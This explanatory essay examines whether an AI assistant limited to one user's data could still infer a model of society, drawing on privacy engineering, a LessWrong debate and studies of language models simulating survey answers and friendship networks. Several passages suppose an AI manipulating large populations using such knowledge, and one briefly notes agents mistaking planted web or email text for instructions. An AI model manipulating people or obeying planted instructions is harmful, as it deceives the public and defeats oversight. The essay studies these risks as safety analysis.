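# Can an AI assistant confined to one user's data still infer a model of society?

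## Confining an assistant to one user, and the argument that it works

Single-user confinement limits an AI assistant to reading and remembering one user's data. The assistant may handle that person's mail, calendar and documents, but it keeps no memory that another person's assistant can reach. Companies want this mainly to keep one customer's secrets from another. Some people who worry about the long-term safety of AI also hope that an assistant that sees only one person's data cannot work out how society as a whole is organized, and so cannot use that knowledge to steer large numbers of people. Whether this hope is sound depends on where an assistant's knowledge of people comes from, how much one person's files reveal about everybody else, and what passes between the many copies of an assistant that run at the same time.

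### What an assistant consists of

Today's assistants run on a large language model, a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training sets. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes training as two steps. In the first, pretraining, the model processes a very large amount of text and other content, and picks up syntax, the connections between words, and "basic facts about the world". A training program shows the model a passage, compares its prediction with the token that actually comes next, adjusts the weights a little to make that token more probable, and moves on to the next passage. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has no settled role.

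Post-training starts from those weights and turns the base model into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers and reward the answers that human raters or automatic checks prefer. Capability gains increasingly come from this stage, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online news article on that year's International AI Safety Report.

A model's weights usually stay fixed after release, and many conversations use the same ones. The conversations differ in their context, the text the model receives at a given moment: the developer's instructions, the exchange so far, and any documents the surrounding software has added. The model computes p(next token | context, weights), and only the context carries anything new about the user. Early models had room for 512 tokens of context, enough to edit a paragraph or two. Current models take millions, enough for several books,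 but the pseudonymous writer Gwern (2025) points out in *Guardian Angels* that this is still too little for a lifetime of mail and reading. Gwern also complains that nothing a user teaches such a model lasts, since an hour spent correcting it leaves the weights unchanged.

Developers work around this by having the software save notes from a conversation and put them back into the context of later ones. The notes can be very plain. Gwern gives "lives in San Francisco" as a typical example. Tools also work through the context. The model writes a request in a fixed format (search the mailbox for "invoice", open Tuesday's calendar, look something up on the web), and the software carries it out and adds the result to the context as text. Stored notes and tools let an assistant act on someone's behalf over a long task.

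Gwern describes pretraining as preparing a model's weights for a whole family of problems, with the context then supplying evidence about which of them the model is facing. On this view, the model already has a prior, a set of assumptions about the world from training, before it sees any of the user's data, and that data narrows the assumptions down.

An assistant is therefore a system with several parts, and a promise about one part may not hold for the others. In *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property*, Salha-Galvan and Xu (2026) describe an assistant whose underlying model never trained on a user's private data but which can still read that user's calendar, emails and past conversations. When the user asks what to do this morning, it may bring up a sensitive medical appointment, perhaps with someone else in the room. They ask developers to distinguish the claim that a model did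 not memorise a user's data from the claim that the system protects the user's privacy, since the first can be true while the second is false.

### Five meanings of "confined to one user"

The phrase "confined to one user" has the same looseness. It can mean at least five things, and each can hold without the others.

- Isolated context means that text from one user's session never enters another's. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, a review of 58 studies, describe a case where it failed. Two people ran the same application in separate sessions on a cloud server, but the sessions shared a cache, a temporary store of recent results, and the cache did not distinguish between them.
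- Isolated memory means that notes saved from one person's conversations come back only in that person's conversations. A voice assistant with one memory for a whole household lacks it, and can repeat one person's confidence to whoever speaks next.
- No training on the user's data means that a person's mail and conversations never alter the weights on which other people's assistants run. The qualification about other people matters. Gwern proposes an assistant that trains continually on one person's emails, chat logs and past sessions, but the altered weights would serve that person alone.
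- No usage statistics means that the provider receives nothing about how people use the assistant, not even anonymous totals.
- No contact with other agents or outside sources rules out web search, and also rules out exchanges with other people's assistants. Chen and colleagues describe networks in which assistants that represent different people pass information, requests and approvals to one another.

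Security researchers use "isolation" in yet another sense. In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) draw five boundaries, between an agent and its user, its tools, the execution of its actions, other agents, and the wider environment. Their main concern is control, meaning whether an agent can mistake a sentence in a web page or an email for an instruction. An assistant could be well isolated in this sense, ignoring every planted command, while its provider trained the next model on everything its users wrote.

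### One mailbox, several answers

An assistant confined to one user might read a single mailbox, summarise its threads and draft replies. Apple's mail features are a well-documented example. Apple states in its September 2026 privacy notice that many of its models run entirely on the user's device. Heavier requests may go to a server system, Private Cloud Compute, which processes them and keeps nothing afterwards. Apple also says it does not train its foundation models on users' private data or interactions. By this description, the product isolates each user's context, keeps no memory on the server that others could reach, and does not train on anyone's mail.

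*Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* describes how Apple learns what people's emails are commonly about without collecting any. Apple has a language model write a large set of invented messages on many topics, such as an invitation to play tennis tomorrow at 11:30. It turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures features like topic, language and length, and sends the embeddings to a small number of devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics. Each device computes embeddings for a few recent emails and finds the invented message whose embedding is closest. It then reports its choice with noise added, so that some reports are random. Apple learns which invented messages are chosen most often across all devices, but not which one any particular device chose. It can use those messages to generate training data, or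 write variations on them (football instead of tennis) and repeat the process.

A simplified example shows how noise can hide individual choices while preserving information about the population. Suppose there are 100 invented messages, and each device reports its true choice half the time and a random one otherwise. If 6% of devices truly match the tennis message, it will receive about 0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × 1% = 3.5% of the reports. Anyone who knows how much noise the devices add can reverse the calculation and recover the 6%. A single report proves almost nothing about its sender, but many reports together give the total quite accurately. This method belongs to a family called differential privacy, which aims to keep totals useful while limiting how much a published result can depend on any one person's data.

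So the emails never leave the device, but the company still learns roughly what its customers write about. Users who decline to share analytics are left out of those statistics, although Apple may still record the approximate size of any request sent to the server, the feature involved and the time taken. The assistant can also search the web when a question needs current information, so it has contact with outside sources. Three of the five conditions hold. The condition on outside sources does not, and the condition on statistics fails outright for anyone who opted in to sharing analytics.

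Other mail-reading assistants meet different combinations of the conditions. Microsoft does not train foundation models on the emails, meetings and chats that its Copilot for Microsoft 365 draws on, but the assistant can show its user anything in the organisation that they have permission to view, which may be far more than one mailbox. With the related Copilot Chat, Microsoft logs prompts and responses and sends short search queries to Bing without linking them to the user's account. Even Gwern's proposal, with tamper-proof servers and end-to-end encryption, would let a personal assistant contribute answers to worldwide datasets of human preferences through privacy-preserving methods. All of these designs could fairly be called private, but none is confined in all five senses.

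### Two reasons for wanting it

The everyday reason for confinement is to stop leaks between users. Chen and colleagues counted 118 distinct risks in their 58 studies that arise when an assistant built around one person comes to involve others, and 94 of these rested on the studies' own empirical evidence. Shared accounts exposed one person's prompts to another. Assistants with a common memory did not always delete or restrict information consistently for different users. The evidence is thinner for people who share nothing visible and are connected only through a provider's servers: three of the 58 studies deal with that situation. For this purpose, confinement succeeds if what one customer told the assistant does not reach the next. It does not matter what the assistant knows about customers in general. (A mailbox also holds the words of people who never used the assistant, and a rule that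 separates users does nothing for them.)

The more ambitious reason is to deny an AI the knowledge it would need to manipulate people on a large scale. A related line of thought in AI safety would build systems without models of human beings at all. The version that concerns personal data came up in 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss rationality and AI, when a member who writes as markov posted *Is AI Safety dropping the ball on privacy?*

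The post starts from the claim that a manipulator needs a good simulation of its target. People manipulate each other with only a rough one, and more data makes it better. The existence of central databases was markov's main worry, ahead of their theft or sale. An email address or phone number can link one database to another, and a capable AI could use the linked records to understand a person's motives better than the person does. The proposed remedies were end-to-end encryption with keys that users hold themselves, storage spread over many machines, and models that run locally. In a footnote, markov doubted that differential privacy or federated learning (training a shared model on many devices without gathering their raw data in one place) would help. The footnote gives no reason, but the mail example suggests one. Both methods let an organisation learn about a population while learning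 little about any individual, so they don't address the fear that the population will be manipulated.

One commenter described two risks. An AI might use leaked data to build a model of your behaviour and target you with it, or it might build a general model of human beings from public social media and the thousands or millions of people who don't much mind being observed. The commenter thought there was already strong evidence that a general model was possible. If so, extra effort on personal privacy would protect only some coordinated groups that took care of their own security, "pockets of sanity" in a population that an AI could already predict.

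markov agreed. The post's author had considered the distinction, could see no realistic way to stop models of humans in general from improving, and wrote that the general kind "seems unstoppable". Anonymised data has uses that people would not want to give up, medical diagnosis among them, and most people would go on handing data over because they do not care or do not know. Hence the post's modest aim, which was to slow the flow of data and gain time.

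Two further comments support the same conclusion. Someone who had worked for several years on machine learning for advertising reported that, among many millions of people, most fall into groups. A system can match a person to a behavioural group and use whatever works on that group, so your privacy would depend on everyone sufficiently like you being just as careful. Another commenter described manipulation as updating. The AI starts with a probability distribution over what human minds are like, and each piece of data about you sharpens it. This kind of learning tends to slow down, so the AI learns most from the early data, and a person who has spent years online may already have revealed most of what there is to learn.

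A commenter also questioned how much such models can do. The post had at first cited Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that used Facebook data, as an example of successful mass manipulation. The commenter objected that the firm's data had been far too crude to make any difference, and markov agreed to remove the line. No one in the exchange tested anything, so markov's agreement doesn't establish that the commenter was right. The exchange is useful because it separates what an AI can learn about a particular person from what it can learn about everybody. Encryption and local storage clearly affect the former, but it is much less obvious that they affect the latter.

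### The argument in four premises

A defender of confinement need not give up as quickly as markov did. After all, the general model in that exchange came from the data of millions of people, and an assistant under strict confinement never sees the data of millions of people. At its strongest, the case for confinement has four premises:

1. The assistant learns about people only from the user's data.
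2. One user's data describes one person.
3. A description of one person says little about others.
4. Separate copies of the assistant do not pool what they learn.

The way assistants work in use supports premise 1. The weights are fixed, anything new arrives through the context, and a confined context holds only one user's material. But the premise also has to cover training, because knowledge acquired then would count just as much. A defender would have to say that training supplies only grammar, reasoning and textbook facts, and that the assistant gains real knowledge of people only once it starts working with its user.

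The second premise fits how people ordinarily think of a mailbox or diary, as a record of its owner's life. It also matches how developers design these products. Chen and colleagues use the term "single-user assumption" for organising information and authority around one primary user. The standard chat format has only one slot for a human speaker.

Premise 3 rests on elementary statistics. Suppose half the people in a country hold some opinion, and a pollster tries to estimate that share by asking n people at random. The standard error, the typical size of the error in the estimate, is √(0.25/n). With a thousand respondents it is about 1.6 percentage points. With one respondent it is 50 points, and the estimate can only be 0% or 100%. One person's answers also cannot show how much people vary or which opinions tend to go together, because both require data from more than one person.

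The same formula shows why the argument needs premise 4. A provider may run a million copies of its assistant, each with access to one person's data. If the copies combined what they had learned, and if users were a random sample of the population, the standard error would fall to 0.05 points. In another LessWrong comment, markov described two ways copies could combine their knowledge. The model could update its weights from many parallel conversations, or all the copies could write to one growing database and consult it when answering. As far as markov knew at the time, deployed models were not learning continuously in the first way; developers trained them, released them and occasionally fine-tuned them.

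Information theory makes the structure of the argument precise. Let S stand for the facts about society, D for one user's data, and K for everything the assistant ends up knowing about people. Mutual information, written I(S;K), measures in bits how much K reduces uncertainty about S. If K depends on S only by way of D, which is what premise 1 requires, then a standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, guarantees that

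I(S;K) ≤ I(S;D).

Reasoning cannot extract more information about society from the data than the data contains. Premises 2 and 3 make the right-hand side small. Premise 4 is needed to keep it small for the whole fleet, because a million data sets that each reveal very little about society can reveal a great deal when one system holds them all.

If all four premises held, an assistant could know its user intimately and still have no model of society, meaning knowledge that lets it answer questions about a population better than some stated baseline does. It could not tell whether its user's opinions were common, or how people of another age or class would respond to a message that had worked on its user. It could still manipulate the user, but it would have no basis for a plan that depended on how millions of others would react. The limit would apply to an assistant of any intelligence, because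 the inequality has no term for intelligence. This is a large part of the argument's appeal, since inspectors could establish safety by checking which data goes where, without having to determine the system's goals.

The conclusion needs all four premises. If premise 1 is false, the assistant can learn about society from sources other than the user. If premise 2 is false, the user's own files already describe a crowd. If premise 3 is false, one person is a better guide to others than the pollster's formula suggests. If premise 4 is false, the provider's copies together amount to a survey. A confined assistant might still lack a model of society if a premise were false, but confinement would not guarantee it. The five conditions on a product bear on premises 1 and 4, which concern where information comes from and where it goes. Premises 2 and 3 concern what people keep in their files and how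 much they resemble one another, and a company cannot make either premise true by separating its users' accounts.

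## What counts as a model of society

According to the argument for confinement, a confined assistant would have no model of society, and so could not beat a stated baseline on questions about a population. The baseline is a simple guessing method that the tester picks for comparison. Before testing a real system, the tester has to name the population, the questions and the baseline.

This definition covers only a system's answers, not what happens inside it. Researchers who study "world models" often also require the network to have an internal state that corresponds to the state of the world, and its answers to depend on that state. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) adds local world models, which work for some situations and not others, and speculates that general-purpose systems will have local world models at best. A model of society can also be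 local. An assistant might know a good deal about American attitudes to taxation and almost nothing about who befriends whom in rural Japan.

### Five kinds of knowledge

Suppose a town's residents are arguing over the expansion of a data centre. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar case to explain why one correct prediction is not enough. A simulated survey may get the level of support right and still be wrong about who supports the plan, why, and what would change their minds. Knowledge about the residents comes in five kinds.

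- Shares are how common a trait or opinion is. What percentage of residents support the expansion?
- Associations are which traits go together. Do people who worry about electricity prices oppose it more often?
- Ties are how people tend to be connected. How often does a supporter have a close friend among the opponents?
- Responses are how groups react to a message or policy. How far would support rise among pensioners if the operator promised lower bills?
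- Particulars are facts about named people, their actual ties and the present state of things. Has Maria in Mill Street signed the petition, who asked her to, and is the petition still open?

Shares, associations, ties and responses are general patterns, and a system can represent them without identifying any resident. Statisticians who work on privacy rely on the same distinction. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Mr. S, a 40-year-old smoker. Medical research has established that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who hears that he smokes can infer that he has a higher risk. Medical researchers discovered this pattern before he was born, without learning anything about him. If he turns out not to smoke, the prediction changes, because it was based on a pattern among smokers.

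Any of the five can be current or out of date. Maria may have moved house, and opinion in the town may have changed. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, compared language models with a survey from September 2019, although the models had trained on text running to 2024 or 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the models' answers reflected one period or a blend of several. Official figures can also differ from one another. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, checked a million invented Korean profiles against government statistics on age, sex and province. For the same profiles, the largest error in any group's share was 1.81 percentage points against the population register for April 2026 and 0.56 points against the 2024 census of Korean nationals.

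### What a model of society is not

A model of the user predicts one person. An assistant that can draft emails its user's colleagues can't tell from the user's own may still be unable to judge how unusual the user is. A model can also match a population's totals without accurately predicting the individuals in it. *Answering the persona, not the person*, a 2026 study that gave language models the attributes of 14,000 real survey respondents, concluded that the results do not support using such simulations as digital twins of individuals, however well their totals might match the survey's.

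A model of human psychology covers how people think in general. Someone may know that people dislike losses more than they enjoy equal gains without knowing what share of Poles favour nuclear power. Such a model overlaps with a model of society mostly in predicting responses, since a general law of persuasion gives a first guess about how any group will react. The "human models" that some AI safety researchers would rather avoid are a broader category. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant apply the term to models of human values and preferences, and to models that imitate other aspects of human thinking or behaviour.

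A database of persons holds facts about individuals. It also contains general patterns implicitly, but someone has to count the records to answer a question about the population. Such patterns can exist without records of real people. Song and Hong examined a million Korean profiles that NVIDIA built to reflect the country's demographic make-up. A user can estimate from them how many women over 70 live in Seoul, but none of the profiles describes a real person. Deleting a database of real people would also not erase any pattern that someone had already learned from it.

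### Three cases

Suppose a sociologist has read every published survey but has met nobody in a particular town and knows nothing about the individuals who live there. She knows how common various traits and opinions are in the country, which of them tend to occur together, how friendships tend to form, and how people in past experiments responded to various appeals. That gives her quite a good model of society, though she has to infer what the town is like from its mix of ages, occupations and so on, and she will be wrong wherever the town is unusual or the surveys are old.

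The shopkeeper on Mill Street knows many current particulars, such as who is ill, who has stopped speaking to whom and who signed the petition last week. He can also count shares and ties for the street, and he remembers how people there responded when he raised the price of bread. His sample of the whole town is small, and it is skewed because neighbours tend to have similar incomes. Whether he has a model of the town depends on whether his guesses about it beat the baseline. A fair test would also have to separate what he learned in the shop from what he learned from newspapers, school and forty years of living in the country.

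A platform that holds everyone's messages has up-to-the-minute details about the whole town, including who is connected to whom. Until someone analyses the messages, they are a database rather than a model. Counting can show how common traits and opinions are, which ones tend to occur together, and what people's social circles typically look like. The effect of a message is harder to measure, because people who saw it may already have differed from those who didn't. The platform would have to show it to some users at random and withhold it from others. Messages are also an imperfect record of opinion, and residents who never use the platform appear only when others mention them.

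The case for confinement depends on the assistant learning about people only from its one user's data. It would fail if the assistant had also learned about society from other sources, such as sociology texts.

### Scores and baselines

The usual score for shares is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. For true shares p and predicted shares q over a set of answers,

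TVD(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(i) − q(i)|.

Suppose residents choose among four answers in shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, and a system with no information guesses 25 percent for each. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15 points. Half their sum is 20 points, a distance of 0.20, which means that 20 percent of the guessed answers would have to move to a different option to match the real ones. Song and Hong point out that the distance also limits the error for any combination of answers. The guess reaches that limit for the first two answers combined, giving them 50 percent when the true share is 70.

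A distance by itself says little about knowledge. In the survey that Grief-Albert and colleagues used, the uniform guess was off by 0.251 on average for the whole public but by 0.343 for people who called themselves very liberal. An error of 0.30 would be worse than ignorance in one case and better in the other. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, build the baseline into the score:

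S = 100 × (1 − TVD of the prediction / TVD of the uniform guess).

A perfect prediction scores 100 and the uniform guess scores 0. If a system predicted 35, 30, 20 and 15 percent for the town, its distance would be 0.05 and its score 75. In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance for a whole data set, because the formula is undefined when people split evenly. Ten of the 45 models they tested scored below zero.

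Another baseline for an assistant confined to one user's data is to assume that everyone agrees with the user. If the user picks the most popular answer, this baseline predicts 100, 0, 0 and 0 percent, and its distance from the truth is 0.60, three times that of the uniform guess. Beating this baseline would therefore prove very little. Last year's survey, or the national figures applied to the town, would be a tougher baseline.

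Total variation distance ignores the order of the answers. Wasserstein distance counts how far apart they lie, so mistaking "strongly agree" for "strongly disagree" counts as a larger error than mistaking it for "agree". A small distance on either measure doesn't guarantee that the simulation puts the right option first, which would matter more to anyone predicting a referendum. Łajewska, Davidson and colleagues (2026) found in *RADIUS* a question on which simulated answers lay only 0.08 from the real ones but put the wrong option first, because people were almost evenly divided.

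For associations, the natural baseline gets every share right but treats the traits as unrelated. Say half the town is retired and half opposes the expansion. If the two were unrelated, retired opponents would make up 25 percent of residents. If they actually make up 40 percent, a system that treats the two as unrelated can get both shares exactly right and still be 0.30 away from the true combinations. Song and Hong use a baseline of this kind. With many questions, researchers compare correlations instead. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, took 68 questionnaire items, which form 2,278 pairs, and checked whether the pairs that went together most strongly in real answers also did so in simulated ones. That score can miss an error that makes every link too strong by a similar amount, so they reported the overall level separately. People can also serve as a baseline.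 *Can AI Understand Human Personality?* (2024) compared AI systems with lay people and experts at predicting which personality traits go together.

Scores for ties include density (the proportion of possible ties that exist) and clustering (how often two friends of the same person are friends with each other). Kilaru, Manikyala and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Generate Realistic Social Networks?*, also measure how far people's ties favour their own group, which sociologists call homophily. They divide the share of ties within groups by the share that group sizes alone would produce. In a club of 50 people split evenly between two parties, chance would put about 49 percent of friendships inside a party. If the real figure is 73 percent, the ratio is about 1.5. They also compare the network's overall shape with that of randomly generated networks. If the members' names were shuffled,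 all these scores would stay the same even though most of the friendships would be wrong, so a tester also has to compare the inferred network with the real one tie by tie.

Testing predictions of how people will respond to a message requires an experiment. Researchers show the message to one random group and not to another, and the difference between the groups' answers is the effect to predict. *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar et al., 2026) compares a language model's predictions of 469 such effects, drawn from 70 American survey experiments, with pooled human forecasts. The language model's predictions tracked the real effects closely but overstated their size, so direction and size need separate scores.

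A system's accuracy about particular people has to be compared with the accuracy of guesses from general patterns. Otherwise, the system will get credit for knowing people it has merely classified. The US Census Bureau gives the example of Bob, who lives in Montana, where 89.4 percent of respondents reported their race as white alone. Anyone who guesses that Bob did too will probably be right without having seen his form. Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, used this point against the Bureau, which had carried out a test attack on its own published statistics. The Bureau combined the statistics with people's addresses, ages and sexes, and inferred race and ethnicity with 75 percent accuracy. Francis got the same accuracy, for a larger part of the population, by assigning each person the majority group of their census block. The attack's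 success rate was therefore poor evidence that it had recovered anyone's actual answers.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė apply a similar standard to opinions. They count a forecast of a person's answers as knowledge of that person only if it is more accurate than a forecast based on how often other people gave each answer. A statistical model using eleven facts about each employee, including age, education and position, improved on that baseline by only 1.0 percent. Success with one kind of knowledge doesn't carry over to another, as Chidichimo and colleagues also found across their tests. They reported this even though their company sells simulated populations and would gain from a simpler answer.

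### Which kinds matter for which harms

Manipulating a population depends above all on responses. A message that raises support by two percentage points in a group of a million wins 20,000 people, and the sender need not know who they are. Shares show which groups are large enough to target, and associations help to find them. Weak predictions about individuals can be enough when they cover many people. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction of human social media reactions* makes this argument about a test with Serbian participants in which the agents did only somewhat better than chance. Manipulating Maria alone requires particulars, such as what she fears and whose advice she trusts.

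People can discriminate using only associations and a single fact about the victim. Bun and colleagues discuss a standard method for estimating a person's ethnicity from their surname and address, using statistics on the make-up of neighbourhoods and the popularity of names. They argue that such an estimate does not violate the person's privacy, because it describes a relationship in the population. That seems right, but a landlord who uses the estimate to reject applicants still discriminates, including against those whose ethnicity the method gets wrong. Dwork showed in *Differential Privacy*, the paper that introduced the idea, that what a database reveals can harm even a person who is not in it.

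Coordinated action, in which many people do something together at a chosen time, requires the most knowledge of ties and particulars. An organiser with general knowledge of ties knows that a call to protest spreads poorly between groups with few friends in common. To get 500 residents into the town square on Saturday, the organiser also has to know who can bring whom, which group chats are active and whether the square is open, and someone trying to stop the protest would want the same information.

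## What a pretrained model knows about society before it meets the user

The argument for confinement assumes that an assistant learns about people only from its user's data, which implies that training gives it no working knowledge of the population. Researchers have in effect tested this many times. They give a language model no private data, or data about one person, ask it to predict the results of a survey or experiment, and compare its predictions with what real people said and did.

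### How predicting text teaches general patterns

In pretraining, the model pays a penalty of −log q for each token, where q is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the training text contains many passages in which a homeowner gives a view on building new houses nearby, and 70 percent are against while 30 percent are in favour. A model that gives each view a probability of 50 percent pays 0.69 on average, using natural logarithms. A model that is 95 percent sure of opposition pays 0.93, because the exceptions cost it so much. The lowest possible average is 0.61, and only a model that predicts 70 and 30 percent achieves it. The general rule is

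average penalty = H(p) + D(p‖q),

where p is the real distribution of continuations and q is the model's. H(p) is the unpredictability that remains even for a perfect model, and D(p‖q) measures how far q is from p, reaching zero only when they are equal. Training shrinks D(p‖q). It therefore moves the model towards the real frequencies, and does so for every context that changes what is likely to come next.

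What comes next in a text often depends on who wrote it. Someone who mentions a mortgage, a union card or a church choir will, on average, go on to say different things from someone who doesn't, and a model that learns these differences predicts text better. Replies, letters and reported conversations also contain evidence of who talks to whom and how people react to news. Much other text describes society directly. Newspapers report polls, statistical offices publish tables and sociologists report experiments, so a model can learn how common an opinion is from thousands of people expressing it or from one sentence that gives the percentage.

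These are frequencies in text, though, and people don't contribute text equally. Someone who posts every day counts for far more than someone who never writes publicly, and fiction and advertising count too. Only measurement can show how closely the result resembles a real population.

### Acting out a poll or stating its result

A language model can produce an opinion poll by emulation or by estimation. In emulation, it answers as one respondent at a time, and the researcher adds up many simulated answers. In estimation, it states the percentages directly. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared the two methods on 59 four-option questions about economic issues from a Pew Research Center survey. The models predicted answers for the American public and for six groups: Democrats, Republicans, the very liberal, the very conservative, Protestants and upper-income people. The researchers tested three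 models with published weights, each as a base model and as its post-trained version.

To get emulated answers from a base model, they wrote the start of an interview in which the participant had just said, for example, "I am a Democrat", added the survey question and let the model continue. They collected 100 continuations per question. They instructed the post-trained versions to answer as a person with that attribute. Since the answers were free text, they used another language model to sort them into the four options, and its labels matched a human annotator's on 74 percent of a sample. For estimation, they gave each model the question with its options and had it fill in the percentages.

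The table gives the total variation distance from the real answers, averaged over the seven populations.

| Model | Emulation | Estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.263 | 0.236 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 0.458 | 0.213 |
| Olmo-3-7B, base | 0.248 | 0.278 |
| Olmo-3-7B, post-trained | 0.372 | 0.285 |
| Olmo-3-32B, base | 0.274 | 0.223 |
| Olmo-3-32B, post-trained | 0.427 | 0.185 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not tested | 0.142 |
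| Uniform guess | 0.271 | 0.271 |

Claude Opus 4.6, the only leading commercial model in the comparison, had no data about any respondent, but its error was about half that of the uniform guess. The small open models did less well, but most also beat the uniform guess when they stated the percentages directly.

Base models were better at emulation than their post-trained versions in every comparison, but they beat the uniform guess in only 11 of 21 cases on this measure. They beat it in 20 of 21 on Wasserstein distance, which penalises a wrong answer less if it is next to the right one, so their errors tended to fall on neighbouring options. The post-trained models gave much more repetitive answers. Two answers from a post-trained model shared 8 to 14 times as much of their wording, measured in pairs of consecutive words, as two answers from its base model.

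Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that post-training settles a model into a single character, the assistant, which then plays the respondent. Post-training may instead reduce variety without any character being involved, and their experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations. Under either one, post-training does not remove the knowledge of the distributions, since two of the three post-trained models stated them more accurately than their base versions did. It did not create that knowledge either, since the base models could already match or beat the uniform guess in most cases. Assistants are post-trained models, so a tester who has a confined assistant play a hundred voters will underestimate what it can reveal when someone asks for the percentages.

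For each of the 15 pairs formed by the six groups, the study also compared the distance between the groups' real answers with the distance between their emulated answers. The two distances correlated at 0.61 to 0.75 for base models and 0.35 to 0.59 for post-trained models. Base models understated the differences, at about 70 percent of their real size, while post-trained models exaggerated them to roughly twice their real size.

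Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, found the same advantage for direct estimation across many more questions and groups. They took 84 questions on political issues from a 2022 survey of about 60,000 Americans and divided the respondents into 20 groups by ideology, gender and race, giving 1,680 question-group pairs. For each pair, the model answered 20 times as a member of the group and separately estimated the group's distribution once. The direct estimate was closer to the real distribution in 77 percent of pairs. The simulated individuals agreed with one another far too much, often all giving the same answer, which helped only where real people were nearly unanimous. The study used GPT-4o-mini, which was small for its time and is now old, so the size of its errors is a poor guide to current assistants.

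Larger models can show the same excess of agreement. Łajewska and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play 1,000 personas. On a question about same-sex relations, 55 percent of real respondents gave the most popular answer, as did 998 personas in one set of 1,000. Across questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the personas identified the most popular answer more often than a simple statistical baseline did, but the baseline's distributions of answers were closer to the real ones.

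### What goes with what, and how much an interview adds

The differences between Democrats and Republicans are associations between a label and an opinion. A harder test of associations is to predict a particular person's answer to one question from their answers to others. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this test on three open-weight models, with data from a survey that followed Taiwan's 2024 elections. The models received a respondent's age, education and similar facts, along with 28 of the respondent's answers, and predicted 14 more. They also received the overall share of each answer, so any gain over guessing the most popular one had to come from knowing which traits and answers tend to occur together.

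That guess was right 46.6 percent of the time, and the best language model 52.1 percent. Ku and colleagues fitted a conventional statistical model to about 960 other respondents, and it reached 58.3 percent. The language model achieved nearly half of that improvement over the guess without data from any of those respondents. A regression that used only demographic facts scored 47.0 percent, barely better than the guess.

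The best-known study of this kind simulated 1,052 Americans. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built an AI interviewer that talked with each participant for about two hours about their life and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, took a personality test, played economic games for money and took part in five experiments. They repeated these tasks two weeks later. For each participant, a language model received the interview transcript and predicted the participant's responses. Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* (2025) reported that the simulations matched people's survey answers 85 percent as accurately as people matched their own answers two weeks later.

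That number needs a baseline beside it. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 and reports these accuracies on the General Social Survey:

| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
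| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Relative to people's own consistency, the interview-based simulation scores 87 percent, while always choosing the most common answer scores 75 percent. In the table's raw accuracies, demographic facts beat the most common answer by about one percentage point, and the interview beat it by about ten. A random fifth of the two-hour interview's transcript still gave 67.1 percent, which preserves most of the gain.

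An accurate simulation of one person isn't a model of society, but the study is relevant to premise 1 because the model has to infer some answers using knowledge from outside the transcript. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews directly contain the answer to about one question in ten and give some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work, a rule that isn't in the transcript and that the model must have learned in training.

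A comparison in the same study gives a rough idea of how much this general knowledge helps prediction. Park and colleagues fitted a conventional statistical model to the answers of other participants, about 840 at a time, and it predicted 72.6 percent of answers from a person's demographic facts and other survey answers. Claude, given one person's survey answers and no one else's, predicted 69.3 percent. Relative to always guessing the most common answer, training on public text gave Claude about three quarters of the improvement that the statistical model got from 840 other people's answers.

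The simulated people's attitudes were too consistent with one another and too closely tied to ideology. The average correlation between two attitudes was 0.12 among real participants, 0.36 in simulations based on demographic facts, and 0.21 in simulations based on interviews and surveys. In the economic games, the interview didn't improve predictions, and no simulation did better than predicting the average choice for everyone. People's accounts of themselves may reveal little about what they do with money at stake, or the model may predict more calculating choices than people make.

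### Who befriends whom

Researchers test a model's knowledge of social ties by having it decide which people on an invented list become friends. For *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily* (2024), Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues created 50 people whose gender, age, ethnicity, religion and political party followed the make-up of the American population. In the method that worked best, the model played one person at a time and picked friends after seeing descriptions of the others and their existing friendships. The researchers generated 30 networks with each method and compared them with eight real friendship networks, including some among physicians, students and prisoners.

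The generated networks had realistic density and clustering. Nearly everyone could reach everyone else through a few links, and a few people had many more friends than the rest. Classical formulas for generating networks were less accurate, even when tuned to the real data. The average distance from the real networks was 0.330 for the language model and 0.499 for the best formula, where 0 means identical distributions. The model's networks were far less realistic when it wrote out the whole network at once. For opinion polls, however, stating the whole distribution works better than acting out its members.

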